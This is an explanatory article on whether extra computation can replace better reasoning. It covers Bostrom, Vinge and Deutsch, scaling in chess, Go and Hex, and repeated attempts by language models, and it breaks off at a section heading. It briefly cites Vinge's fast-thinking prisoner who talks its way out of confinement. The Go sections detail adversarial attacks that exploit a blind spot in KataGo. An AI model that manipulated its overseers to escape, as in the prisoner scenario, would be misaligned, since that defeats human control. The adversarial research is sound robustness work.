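# Can more thinking substitute for better thinking on hard problems?

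## What it means to think more, faster or better

A person or machine working on hard problems can improve in two ways. It can do more of the thinking it already does: work longer, run faster, try again, or share the job with others of the same skill. Or it can think better, which means having better ideas and judging them more soundly for the same effort. People have long asked whether more thinking can replace better thinking when comparing committees with geniuses. Writers on artificial intelligence have asked the same question about machines since the early 1990s, and the mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 have made it practical.

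Suppose a great mathematician proves a theorem that had defeated everyone else. Perhaps a thousand competent mathematicians working for a year, or one working a thousand times faster, could also have found the proof. Both arrangements supply a thousand years of thought, but the thousand people have to divide the problem and tell one another what they have found, while the fast mathematician can use each result immediately in the next step. Both might still fail to find the proof, even if they produced a lot of other competent mathematics.

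Nobody can run this experiment on people, but researchers routinely run versions of it on AI systems, because they can copy a system or let it work longer whenever they can pay for the computation.

### The basic terms

The systems in question are mostly language models. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings. Developers set these numbers by training the model, which means running it on huge amounts of text and other data and adjusting the numbers until its output improves. A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes them one at a time, each depending on the ones before. Many models write out their working before they answer, so a researcher can measure how long a model has "thought" by counting tokens.

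Training compute is the computation used to make a model, and inference compute is the computation the finished model uses on a problem. *More thinking* means additional computation or labour by a problem-solver whose skill stays fixed. Its closest equivalent in AI is extra inference compute, which doesn't change the model's skill. *Better thinking* means higher quality per step, from a problem-solver that judges, generates or understands better with the same computation. Developers get it mostly through training, though the distinction blurs when they train a model on the results of its own longer thinking.

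An agent is a model that acts over many steps, using tools such as code and search. A verifier is a procedure that checks whether a proposed answer is right, such as a program that checks a proof line by line. Verifiers matter a great deal when substituting more attempts for better ones, because they can pick out one right answer among 999 wrong ones, and the wrong attempts cost only money. Without a verifier, somebody has to recognise the right answer, and may lack the judgement to do so.

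Steps are serial when each must wait for the one before it, and parallel when they can happen at the same time. Marking a pile of exam papers is parallel work, so ten markers finish in about a tenth of the time one would take. A long calculation in which each line depends on the one before is serial, so adding people doesn't shorten it, though working faster shortens both kinds of task.

Researchers usually plot the effect of extra computation on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the amount by the same factor, as in 1, 10, 100, 1,000. A straight line on such a chart means that each equal gain requires multiplying the computation again, though it is easy to misread as equal gains from equal additions. If a model's score rises by five points with each tenfold increase in computation, a rise of twenty points takes ten thousand times the original amount.

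### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Comparisons of kinds of extra intelligence usually start with philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which distinguishes three ways a system could vastly outperform human minds.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but several orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom's example is a computer emulation of a human brain. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon; at a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives a rough physical argument that such speeds are possible. Neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, while transistors switch billions of times. Even if it took a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural spike,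 hardware that existed in 2025 would still be ten thousand times faster. This argument covers only how fast the right computation could run once somebody knew what it was. Bostrom worries that a human-like mind might fall into a rut, or go mad, over thousands of years of its own time. With a fixed memory, it would also eventually have to forget one thing for each new thing it learned.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many general domains, far exceeds that of any present system. Firms and academic fields are familiar small-scale versions. In an earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom did not count them as superintelligences, partly because they do much worse than a single brain in many areas. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. According to Bostrom, collectives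 excel when people can split a problem into parts, work on them in parallel and check each result separately.

Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population, to show what numbers alone might do. If at least one person in every ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has at least 700,000 of them alive at once. But MegaEarth's power comes partly from these rare talents, so the example adds quality as well as quantity. A thousand copies of one competent mathematician would include no such outliers.

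Bostrom's third form, quality superintelligence, is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom admits that the idea is unclear, since nobody has met a mind more capable than the best human ones, so he explains it through minds that lack some ability most people have. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do, and ants live in large, well-ordered societies, yet none of these animals can reason abstractly. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise simple tunes, although their minds work normally in most other respects. Some abilities evidently depend on particular circuitry as well as on general processing power. There may therefore be talents that no human has but that a system with no more computing power than a human brain could have.

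Bostrom distinguishes what a system can do itself, its *direct reach*, from what it can do by first building something else, its *indirect reach*. All three forms have the same indirect reach, because any of them could in time develop the technology to create the other two. The thousand mathematicians, for example, might never find the proof themselves but might, after long enough, build a machine that finds it. AI systems can also extend their reach this way when they help design their successors, and forecasters of AI research have to judge how much this matters.

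Bostrom finds no definite ordering of speed, numbers and quality by direct reach, the range of problems each can solve directly. Speed suits long series of steps that must be taken in order, and numbers suit work that can be divided. He considers quality the most capable form, though only "in some vague sense", because it could solve problems that are, for practical purposes, beyond the direct reach of the other two. He asks whether an office building full of hacks could have written *In Search of Lost Time*, and expects the problems that defeat a crowd to have many interlocking parts and no intermediate steps that can be checked separately. This is a conjecture with illustrations, and its useful part is the prediction about where quantity should fail, because experimenters can test it.

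### A dog's mind at high speed

Doubts about speed are older than Bostrom's book. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) used "weak superhumanity" to mean a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. Vinge thought that a prisoner who could think a million times faster than the jailers would surely, over years of the prisoner's own time, come up with "helpful advice" that led to escape. "Strong superhumanity" would be something more, and Vinge illustrated the difference by imagining a dog's mind running at high speed: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human ..." Vinge clearly expected the answer to be no, but added that the result might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired before it was sped up.

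Four years later, Bostrom put the same question to a mailing list in *Genius dogs* (1997) and offered a joke answer. He imagines training twenty poodles to carry out the basic operations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by simple rules and can perform any computation, given enough tape and time. He then scans the poodles into a computer and speeds them up to run a program for genius. The system uses the majority's output and gives any dog that disagrees a virtual electric shock.

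Replying to Bostrom's joke in *Genius dogs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997) objected that the intelligence belongs to the program, whoever executes its steps. In the same thread, Anders Sandberg (1997) distinguished the ability to find good solutions from the ability to solve many problems in a given time, and argued that speeding up a mind raises only the second. Hal Finney (1997) pointed out that Bostrom had taken the superintelligent program for granted, when the interesting question is how hard such a program is to create. Finney doubted that an average person would ever arrive at general relativity, however long he thought about it, and proposed testing this by giving an ordinary man unlimited time on the hardest Mensa puzzles.

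Bostrom replied in a second message to the list (1997), conceding that the dogs themselves would not be intelligent. But he argued that an ordinary programmer with an arbitrarily powerful computer might need only a week's teaching to program a superintelligence on it, perhaps by something as crude as simulating evolution. Quantity might therefore replace quality in principle, though the method would be too inefficient to use in practice.

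Vinge's dog example makes it hard to believe that speed can close every gap in ability. But it applies to the gap between a competent mathematician and a great one, or between people and some future machine, only if those gaps resemble the one between dogs and people, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Unlike a dog, a mediocre mathematician can write down a partial result or learn a technique from a book, and he regularly follows proofs that he could not have found. Extra time is more useful to a mind that can store its earlier work and build on it.

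### Deutsch's case for universality

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computation, takes the opposite view. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate any other. He concludes that human brains, being computers of this kind, can think anything an artificial mind can, subject only to limits of speed and memory, which technology can equalise.

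Deutsch also holds that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that has an explanation. The forum thread *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* reproduces his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that our brains may be unable to understand parts of reality, just as a chimpanzee's can't understand quantum theory. Deutsch answers that if the obstacle is speed or memory, computers will help us overcome it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If the obstacle is anything else, then Rees is saying that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch regards as little better than an appeal to the supernatural. Alan Forrester's *Notes on "Superintelligence" by Nick Bostrom* (2016) agrees with Deutsch and adds that if there were things we could not understand, they would interact with the things we can, so we could not properly understand anything.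 That seems too strong, since astronomers predicted eclipses accurately for centuries before anyone knew what makes the sun shine.

Readers in the forum thread raised a better objection. A universal machine has unlimited memory and a brain does not, so limited memory also limits which theories a person can entertain. One reader added that carrying out a computation is different from understanding it, because a person with endless paper could work through a huge calculation and have no idea what the result meant. Deutsch's supporters reply that people can make more memory as they need it, and that his claim about explanation goes beyond the claim about computation, but the disagreement is unresolved in the thread.

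In the case of the thousand mathematicians, the more serious gap in the argument is that it leaves out how much computation a problem takes. Bostrom accepts the formal equivalence in a note to *Superintelligence* but then sets it aside. He observes that one could teach a person with an IQ of 85 to work through the steps of a Turing machine, and that person would presumably still not come up with general relativity. Deutsch similarly granted, in the interview *David Deutsch* with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that even the age of the universe would not be long enough for us to solve some travelling-salesman problems, which ask for the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

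There are about 7 × 10⁷⁹ different round trips through sixty cities. A computer that checked them one by one would never finish, and a computer a million times faster could handle only three more cities in the same time. Yet mathematicians have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities, using methods that rule out almost all routes without checking them individually. Both approaches would find the shortest route given enough time, but that equivalence doesn't matter when choosing between them in practice.

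Patel then asked whether the 21 to 24 percent of Americans who fall in the lowest band of an adult literacy survey, and cannot reliably total a bank deposit slip, could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that in a group so large, the cause must be "software" and not hardware. Such people could get there, but they might first have to absorb much of a culture, as emigrants absorb a new language. This reply preserves universality but weakens the case that more thinking can substitute for better thinking. If minds differ in their software, running worse software faster does not make it better. A mind can rewrite its own software by learning, and more time gives it more chances to do so, but how often that happens is an empirical question.

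Deutsch believes that early humans already had the brains for creative thought, but went through hundreds of thousands of years of near stasis because their cultures suppressed new ideas. Forrester applies the point to machines, arguing that people thought at today's speed for thousands of years without making much progress, so thinking faster "isn't necessarily much use". Even the strongest universalists, then, do not promise that enough thinking will solve a hard problem.

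### Exchange rates and ceilings

A yes-or-no answer is probably the wrong thing to ask for. Two narrower questions have answers that researchers can measure.

The *exchange rate* between more thinking and better thinking is how much extra thinking a weaker system needs to match a given gain in quality. For example, a naive method of sorting a list takes roughly *n*² steps for *n* items, while a good one takes roughly *n* log₂ *n*. To keep up, the naive method needs a computer about 50,000 times faster on a list of a million items, and more than 30 million times faster on a list of a billion. Because the rate can worsen as problems grow, a rate measured on easy problems may greatly understate how much extra thinking the weaker system needs on hard ones.

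The value of extra thinking also depends on its kind. A commenter on Forrester's notes quotes a post arguing that an AI a hundred times faster than a person is worth roughly a hundred people. By the same reckoning, an AI a billion times faster would add only about a seventh to the thinking power of seven billion humans, and would hardly change the world. This treats speed and headcount as interchangeable. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, proposes drawing a separate curve for each task and each kind of increase. In its example, someone working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one does. The post's estimate holds for work that divides perfectly, but undervalues speed for other work.

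The other question is whether extra thinking of a given kind has a *ceiling*, a level of performance it does not pass however much of it is done. If a bathroom scale jitters and also reads two kilograms heavy, averaging a thousand weighings removes the jitter but not the two-kilogram error. Similarly, repetition can help a problem-solver a lot if its errors are random, but not at all if it makes the same mistake every time, in which case copies of it will agree on the same wrong answer.

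These two measures give a workable meaning to "qualitatively new ability", a phrase that writers on AI use loosely. A system has such an ability, compared with a weaker one, if it solves problems that the weaker one does not solve at any affordable budget. What is affordable depends on the price of computation, so an ability can be qualitatively new one year and merely convenient a few years later. An experiment with a finite budget also cannot distinguish a true ceiling from a terrible exchange rate. A flat curve shows that one more tenfold increase in budget didn't help, but concluding that no later increase would help requires a reason, such as a known bias in how the system chooses its answers.

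Pure speed makes answers arrive sooner, but it changes which answers are found only if time was the limit. Suppose the competent mathematician would need three hundred years of steady work to reach the proof. At normal speed the mathematician would die first, but at a thousand times normal speed the proof would take less than four months. Suppose instead that the mathematician has about ten years' worth of ideas on the problem and would then start repeating them. At a thousand times normal speed, those ideas would run out in less than four days.

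## Chess and Go: how much strength extra search buys, and which errors it leaves

Researchers can measure the effect of more thinking unusually cleanly in board games, because they can vary the amount and hold everything else fixed. A chess program can examine a thousand positions before each move or a hundred million, judging each position in the same way. Researchers can then measure how much the extra search helps by having the program play a few thousand games.

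### Elo ratings

People who test game programs measure strength with Elo ratings, a system that chess players devised for themselves. It predicts results from the difference between two ratings. If player *i* has rating *r*ᵢ and player *j* has rating *r*ⱼ, then *i*'s expected score is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ)/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 percent, a lead of 200 gives 76 percent and a lead of 400 gives 91 percent.

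*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) uses an equivalent form that makes the arithmetic easier. Each player has a strength γ and a rating of 400 log₁₀ γ, and player *i*'s expected score against player *j* is γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ). A player with twice the opponent's strength is therefore rated about 120 points higher and has an expected score of two-thirds. A player with ten times the strength is rated 400 points higher and has an expected score of ten-elevenths.

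Ratings are relative, so 3,000 on one list may mean something different from 3,000 on another. Using them also assumes that players fall into a single order. Rock, paper and scissors would all get the same rating, although each always loses to one of the others.

### How a program searches

A traditional chess program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those, until it reaches a chosen depth. It scores the position at the end of each line with an evaluation, a formula or small neural network that gives higher numbers to positions better for the program. Then it works backward, taking the lowest score on the opponent's turns, because that is the opponent's best reply, and the highest on its own. Suppose capturing a pawn allows two replies, worth +3 and −5, while castling allows two replies, worth +1 and 0. Capturing is then worth −5 and castling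 0, so the program castles.

A typical chess position has about thirty legal moves, so six half-moves (three by each side) lead to 30⁶, or roughly 730 million, lines of play. Programs skip most of them. Alpha-beta pruning, the standard method, drops a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than a move already examined. In the best case, this lets a program look twice as deep for the same work. Modern engines also drop moves that merely look unpromising, which makes nominal depth an unreliable way to compare engines. In *Experiments*, a collection of tests on a computer chess site, an old-fashioned engine called ProDeo scored 92 percent against the far stronger Stockfish 8 when both searched to a nominal depth of four half-moves, but only 30 percent at depth twelve. Stockfish skips so many moves that its shallow searches miss simple tactics, so testers usually compare engines by time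 or by nodes, the positions a search examines.

Go has many more moves per position than chess, and nobody has written a good formula for evaluating a position. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program in which a neural network guides the search. For any position, the network produces a probability for each move and a value, which estimates the chance of winning. During training, the search runs 1,600 simulations per move. Each simulation starts at the current position and steps down the tree, always taking the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average value of the positions examined so far beyond that move. *U* is a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the network's probability for the move and *N* is the number of times the search has taken it. When a simulation reaches a new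 position, the network evaluates it once, and the program updates the averages along the path. After the simulations, the program generally plays the move it has taken most often.

The bonus sends early simulations to the moves the network rates highest. It shrinks as a move accumulates visits, so the search turns to other moves if the results are poor. The network therefore determines which lines the search examines and supplies the values at their ends.

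### What a doubling is worth in chess

*time odds matches*, an experiment from 2021 that ran to 35,750 games, set eleven chess engines to play against themselves, with one copy getting twice as long per move. The gains in Elo points for four of them were:

| Engine (approximate rating) | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 (3,700) | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
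| Stockfish 11 (3,500) | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 |
| Clover 2.4 (3,200) | 112 | 98 | 87 | 64 |
| Fruit 2.1 (2,700) | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 |

Strong engines gained less from a doubling than weak ones, and most gained less as the games got slower. Gains also shrank as engines searched deeper. *Experiments* reports that a ninth half-move added 254 points to Stockfish 9, while each half-move beyond the twentieth added only about 30. ProDeo gained 429 points from its second half-move and fewer than 100 from each one after the thirteenth.

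Some of this shrinkage comes from the rating formula. The best engines draw most of their games against themselves, and draws pull the score towards one half however clearly one side wins the rest. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Laskos quotes another forum member, Adam Hair, as saying that the gain per doubling falls much less when draws are left out. The scores in *time odds matches* fit this. With two seconds against one, Stockfish 14 drew 84 percent of its games but won about five for each loss. With sixteen seconds against eight, it drew 89 percent and still won more than four for each loss. Fruit, which draws much less, won between three and four for each loss at both speeds. Extra time clearly still improves Stockfish's play, but chess is probably a draw when both sides play well enough, so the improvement changes few results.

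*Useful data*, the Stockfish project's page of test results, compares longer search with parallel search. Giving the program eight times as long on one processor thread added 218 rating points, or about 73 per doubling. Giving it eight threads and the usual time added 179. Tree search can therefore be split among threads fairly well, though nearly a fifth of the gain is lost.

The same page shows how much extra time an older engine needs to match a newer one. Stockfish 14, three major versions behind Stockfish 17, needs about six times as long to play equally well in fast games, where each side gets ten seconds plus a tenth of a second per move. In games six times slower, it needs about sixteen times as long, though that figure is an extrapolation because the testers stopped at eight times, where Stockfish 17 was still ahead. In one set of openings, Stockfish 17 led by about 165 points at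 both speeds when the engines had equal time. But each doubling of thinking time gained Stockfish 14 about 60 points in the fast games and only about 40 in the slow ones, so it needed more doublings to catch up in the slow games. The Stockfish project tells users who upgrade from version 14 only that they can analyse games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality.

Newer engines both search and judge positions better. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* isolates the effect of judgement by running Stockfish 13 with its neural-network evaluation and with the older handwritten one. Below about 700 nodes per move, the handwritten evaluation did just as well. At the highest budgets, the neural-network version reached the same rating with one-sixteenth as many nodes. It takes about twice as long per node, so it needed roughly one-eighth as much time. As with the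 sorting methods in the previous section, the bigger the job, the larger the multiple of computation the weaker method needs to match the stronger one.

### Playing without search

The most extreme comparison removes the search. The AlphaGo Zero network, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055. With its tree search and five seconds per move, the same network reached 5,185. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015, at 3,144, and AlphaGo Lee, which beat the world-class professional Lee Sedol in 2016, at 3,739. Search alone took the program from slightly below AlphaGo Fan to far above AlphaGo Lee. Under the Elo formula, the 2,130-point gap means odds of about 200,000 to one in favor of the version with search. Nobody could play enough games to check that directly, so the figure depends on results against a chain of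 opponents with ratings in between.

The 2,130-point gain took many times the computation of the network alone, since five seconds on four specialised processors allowed thousands of evaluations per move. But the comparison also understates the value of search, because even the network's 3,055 points depended heavily on what it had learned by imitating earlier searches.

Chess programmers have tried to move nearly all of the search into training. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the value of every legal move in every position from ten million human games on the website Lichess, 15 billion estimates in all. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict those values. It plays the move with the highest predicted value, without searching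 ahead. The largest version reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs on the site was only 2,299, because ratings depend on the opponents. The network can play without search only because Stockfish did the searching beforehand, and labelling the positions would have taken a single processor about 8,900 days.

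The network was still weaker than Stockfish, which had produced its training data. In a tournament among programs it rated 2,299, against 2,711 for Stockfish at the speed used to produce that data. The tournament also included AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero, an open project on the same principles. AlphaZero rated 1,777 using only its policy network, which picks a likely move, and 1,992 using only its value network, which compares the positions that follow each legal move. With 400 simulations it rated 2,470. Leela rated 2,292 with its policy network, 2,418 with its value network and 2,858 with 400 simulations. Leela's value network, comparing only about thirty moves, thus came within about fifty points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations. Ruoss and colleagues warn that the programs differ in training and in the information they receive, so the comparison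 illustrates the trade-off between search and network quality more than it measures it.

### Training against search in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, made the measurement under more controlled conditions, using the game of Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped grid, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones chose Hex because changing the size of the board makes the game easier or harder without changing the rules. Using AlphaZero's method, he trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and played the snapshots against one another, with 1,024 games per pair. His fixed reference point was MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and his best networks matched it.

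For each board, Jones plotted the best rating any network achieved with a given amount of training compute. Above a minimum level of training, the rating rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in compute, until play was perfect. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. The curves rose smoothly on every board, though Jones had wondered whether they would jump when a network acquired some key insight.

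Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes per move on the 9×9 board. At a fixed playing strength, ten times more training replaced about fifteen times more search. The two multiples are close, but they apply to very different totals, because training is done once and search is repeated on every move. A program that will play only a few games should therefore get less training and more search than one that will play millions. Jones had thought of search as taking much less computation than training, so he was surprised that one could so easily substitute for the other. On reflection, he decided the key difference was that a search has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it in all of them.

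This exchange rate describes the whole family of networks, but it does not hold indefinitely for any single network. As its search grew, each fixed snapshot gained strength slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all, and reaching a higher level required a better-trained network. *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling* (Cscuile, 2018) reported a similar slowdown at a much larger scale, where one fixed Leela network gained only 1 to 7 points per doubling above 400,000 nodes per move.

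### A model with random numbers

Jones noticed that an agent with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of their games. A suggestion from the AI researcher Paul Christiano led him to a simple model in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws *m* numbers and the other draws *n*, each of the *m* + *n* numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability *m*/(*m* + *n*), which is 2/3 when *m* is twice *n*.

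The formula is the same as the one for Elo strength, with the number of random draws in place of γ. The model therefore implies exactly 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute. Jones measured about 500, which corresponds to winning about 70 percent of games with twice the compute. He speculates that in a complicated game like Hex, each player might in effect pick from a pool of strategies proportional in size to its compute, and the better pick wins. But he treats the match between the model and his results as a coincidence until somebody finds it in other games.

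Neumann and Gros found that playing strength grows more slowly with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago than in Hex. They write strength as a power of training compute, γ ∝ *C*^α. The random-number model requires α = 1, and they calculate that Jones's Hex data give about 1.3. Their own networks gave 0.55 in both games, which is 220 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, or a 59 percent score with twice the compute. They don't know why Hex is different, but suggest that the type of game or the shape of the network may be responsible. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, larger networks get worse in some games where end-of-game positions are unusually common, because they improve on those positions at the expense of important early ones.

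The random-number model is still a useful picture of what more thinking does when every attempt is equally good. A player with one-tenth of the opponent's draws wins one game in eleven, and can always catch up by drawing more. But there is a ceiling on what extra draws can do if a flaw in one player's play keeps its numbers below 0.9 while the opponent's range from 0 to 1. The flawed player will never exceed 0.9, even with a million draws. An opponent with only 22 draws has a 90 percent chance of drawing at least one number above 0.9, and so of winning.

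### Errors in the evaluation

In the 1970s Hans Berliner described one source of such flaws, the horizon effect. Suppose a program is about to lose its queen whatever it does, but can delay the loss by giving up a pawn. If the delay pushes the queen's capture past the depth of the search, the program counts only the lost pawn, so it gives up the pawn and then loses the queen anyway. Searching deeper fixes that mistake, but the same thing can happen again at the new depth limit.

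Extra depth helps less with fortresses. A fortress is a defensive set-up that the attacker cannot break, however many more pieces it has. An evaluation that weights pieces heavily will score it as winning for the attacker, and a deeper search reaches more positions with the same pieces and the same wrong score. In principle the search could find the draw through the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim one after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, but that is a hundred half-moves away. In *time odds matches*, Stockfish 14 searched to an average depth of about 29 half-moves on one processor core and 37 on twenty.

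The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose publicised a position of this kind in 2017. White has a king and four pawns, while Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and several pawns besides the king. But the pawns lock in Black's queen and rooks, and all three bishops move only on dark squares. White can draw by keeping the king on light squares, where the bishops can't attack it. A person who notices this can solve the problem without calculating long lines of moves, but engines at the time scored the position as an easy win for Black.

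In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Tom Zahavy and colleagues at DeepMind tried to reduce such errors by training a group of AlphaZero players to play differently from one another. As a group, these players solved twice as many challenging puzzles, including Penrose positions, as ordinary AlphaZero. This is like weighing yourself on several scales with different faults instead of repeatedly on one that always reads two kilograms heavy. Choosing the most suitable player for each opening also raised the rating, but only by about 50 points.

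### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Go programs have a larger flaw, which their users overlooked for years. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary, a program trained solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary could query KataGo's network while planning its moves, and training it took about 14 percent as much compute as training KataGo. It gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often corrects this only one move before the capture. The adversary otherwise plays terribly and loses to human amateurs.

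Without search, KataGo lost every game to the adversary. With 4,096 visits (simulations) per move, at which Wang and colleagues estimate that it is much stronger than the best human players, it lost 97.3 percent. It lost 82 percent with a million visits and 72 percent with ten million, which take more than an hour per move on good home hardware. The adversary made only 600 visits per move, so at ten million KataGo was searching more than 16,000 times as much. Giving the adversary more visits did not help it, because its advantage came from exploiting one particular weakness.

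Between 4,096 and ten million visits, the adversary's lead over KataGo shrinks from about 620 Elo points to about 165, or roughly 40 points per doubling of visits. If that rate continued, KataGo would break even at about 160 million visits, or at least sixteen hours per move. This is a rough extrapolation, since each of the two larger budgets was tested in only fifty games. But it suggests that search was slowly overcoming the flaw rather than reaching a ceiling, though no player would spend that long on each move to draw level with an opponent that amateurs beat.

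People can use the trick without a computer. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 percent of games on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones, which are placed on the board at the start and give an enormous advantage. When the world's strongest professional, Shin Jinseo, played KataGo in an official match in 2026, he received two handicap stones and extra time to make the contest roughly even, as Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) reports. KataGo is still far better than people at Go in general, but a single rating hides this weakness, which the adversary can exploit even though it loses to amateurs.

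### Attempts at repair

More search was a poor defense against the attack, so KataGo's developers tried better training. From December 2022, they started 0.08 percent of the program's practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary then won none of its fifty games against a network from May 2023, even though KataGo made only 32 visits per move. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, and it won 47 percent of games with a slightly different version of the ring when KataGo made 4,096 visits per move.

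Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair on later networks, along with two of their own. One was nine rounds of training in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, in case local processing caused the weakness. New adversaries beat programs with each of the three repairs. Each adversary in the table trained against the program it faces or a closely related one.

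| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games the adversary won | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

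By improving the network's judgement, the repairs made extra search more useful. On the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the adversary that won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 network won only 27 percent when KataGo had 65,536 visits. The page on *Iterated adversarial training* describes another that won 91.5 percent against the nine-round program at 512 visits and only 5 percent at 4,096. Eight times more search nearly eliminated that attack, whereas ten million visits had not been enough to protect the original KataGo. Other variants of the ring attack still worked even when the program searched heavily.

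The repaired networks seem to have learned particular shapes. People see the variants as the same problem, and a novice can learn to defend against them all from a short explanation. The networks had to learn each variant from examples and then failed on the next one. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that practises only against an opponent with the same blind spot seldom loses because of it. They found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute, so training on a much larger variety of attacks might eventually work.

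### Unlimited search

All these errors come from stopping the search too early. Chess and Go are finite, so a program that searched every line to the end would need no evaluation and would play perfectly. But Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states, far too many to search. A billion computers, each checking a billion states per second since the Big Bang, would have covered less than one state in 10¹³⁶.

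A cleverer method might not have to visit every state, but there are limits to what it can do in general. Chinese rules forbid a player to recreate an earlier board position, so the legal moves depend on the history of the game. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History is Complete for Exponential Space* (2026) shows that, for boards of any size and a compactly described history, deciding who wins is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. No method can therefore solve every case with memory that grows only as a fixed power of that size. The theorem doesn't rule out a special trick for the ordinary 19×19 board, but finding one would count as better thinking.

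Hex gives some idea of how much computation good judgement can save. Each cell is empty, black or white, so moving from an 8×8 board to a 9×9 one multiplies the number of possible arrangements by 3¹⁷, or about 129 million. But in Jones's experiments, the training compute needed to match perfect play increased only sevenfold.

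## Many attempts at one problem, and choosing among them

In Jones's random-number model of Hex, the highest number wins, so a player with more draws benefits automatically. Asking a language model to try a problem again is also a kind of draw, because models generate each token partly at random and usually produce a different attempt. But with a language model, somebody has to pick out the best attempt.

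### Coverage

Suppose a model has probability *p* of solving a particular problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

*Coverage*, also called pass@k, is the average of this probability over a set of problems. It is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is right.

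If each attempt has a probability *p* = 0.001 of being right, a thousand attempts give about a 63 percent chance of at least one right answer. If *p* = 0.000001, they give about a 0.1 percent chance, and reaching an even chance would take roughly 693,000 attempts. A thousand failures in a row therefore don't show that *p* is zero.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Their best-known result used SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs reported in software projects. On each attempt, an agent read and edited the code, and the researchers used the project's own tests to check whether it had fixed the bug. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent of the problems with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 percent with one attempt.

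These models are long out of date, but the experiment showed how much a single attempt can understate a model's ability. A much smaller model, Gemma-2B, solved 0.02 percent of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1 percent with 10,000. The Pythia models solved none of them even with 10,000 attempts, perhaps because they were trained on less code.

### Why coverage grows slowly

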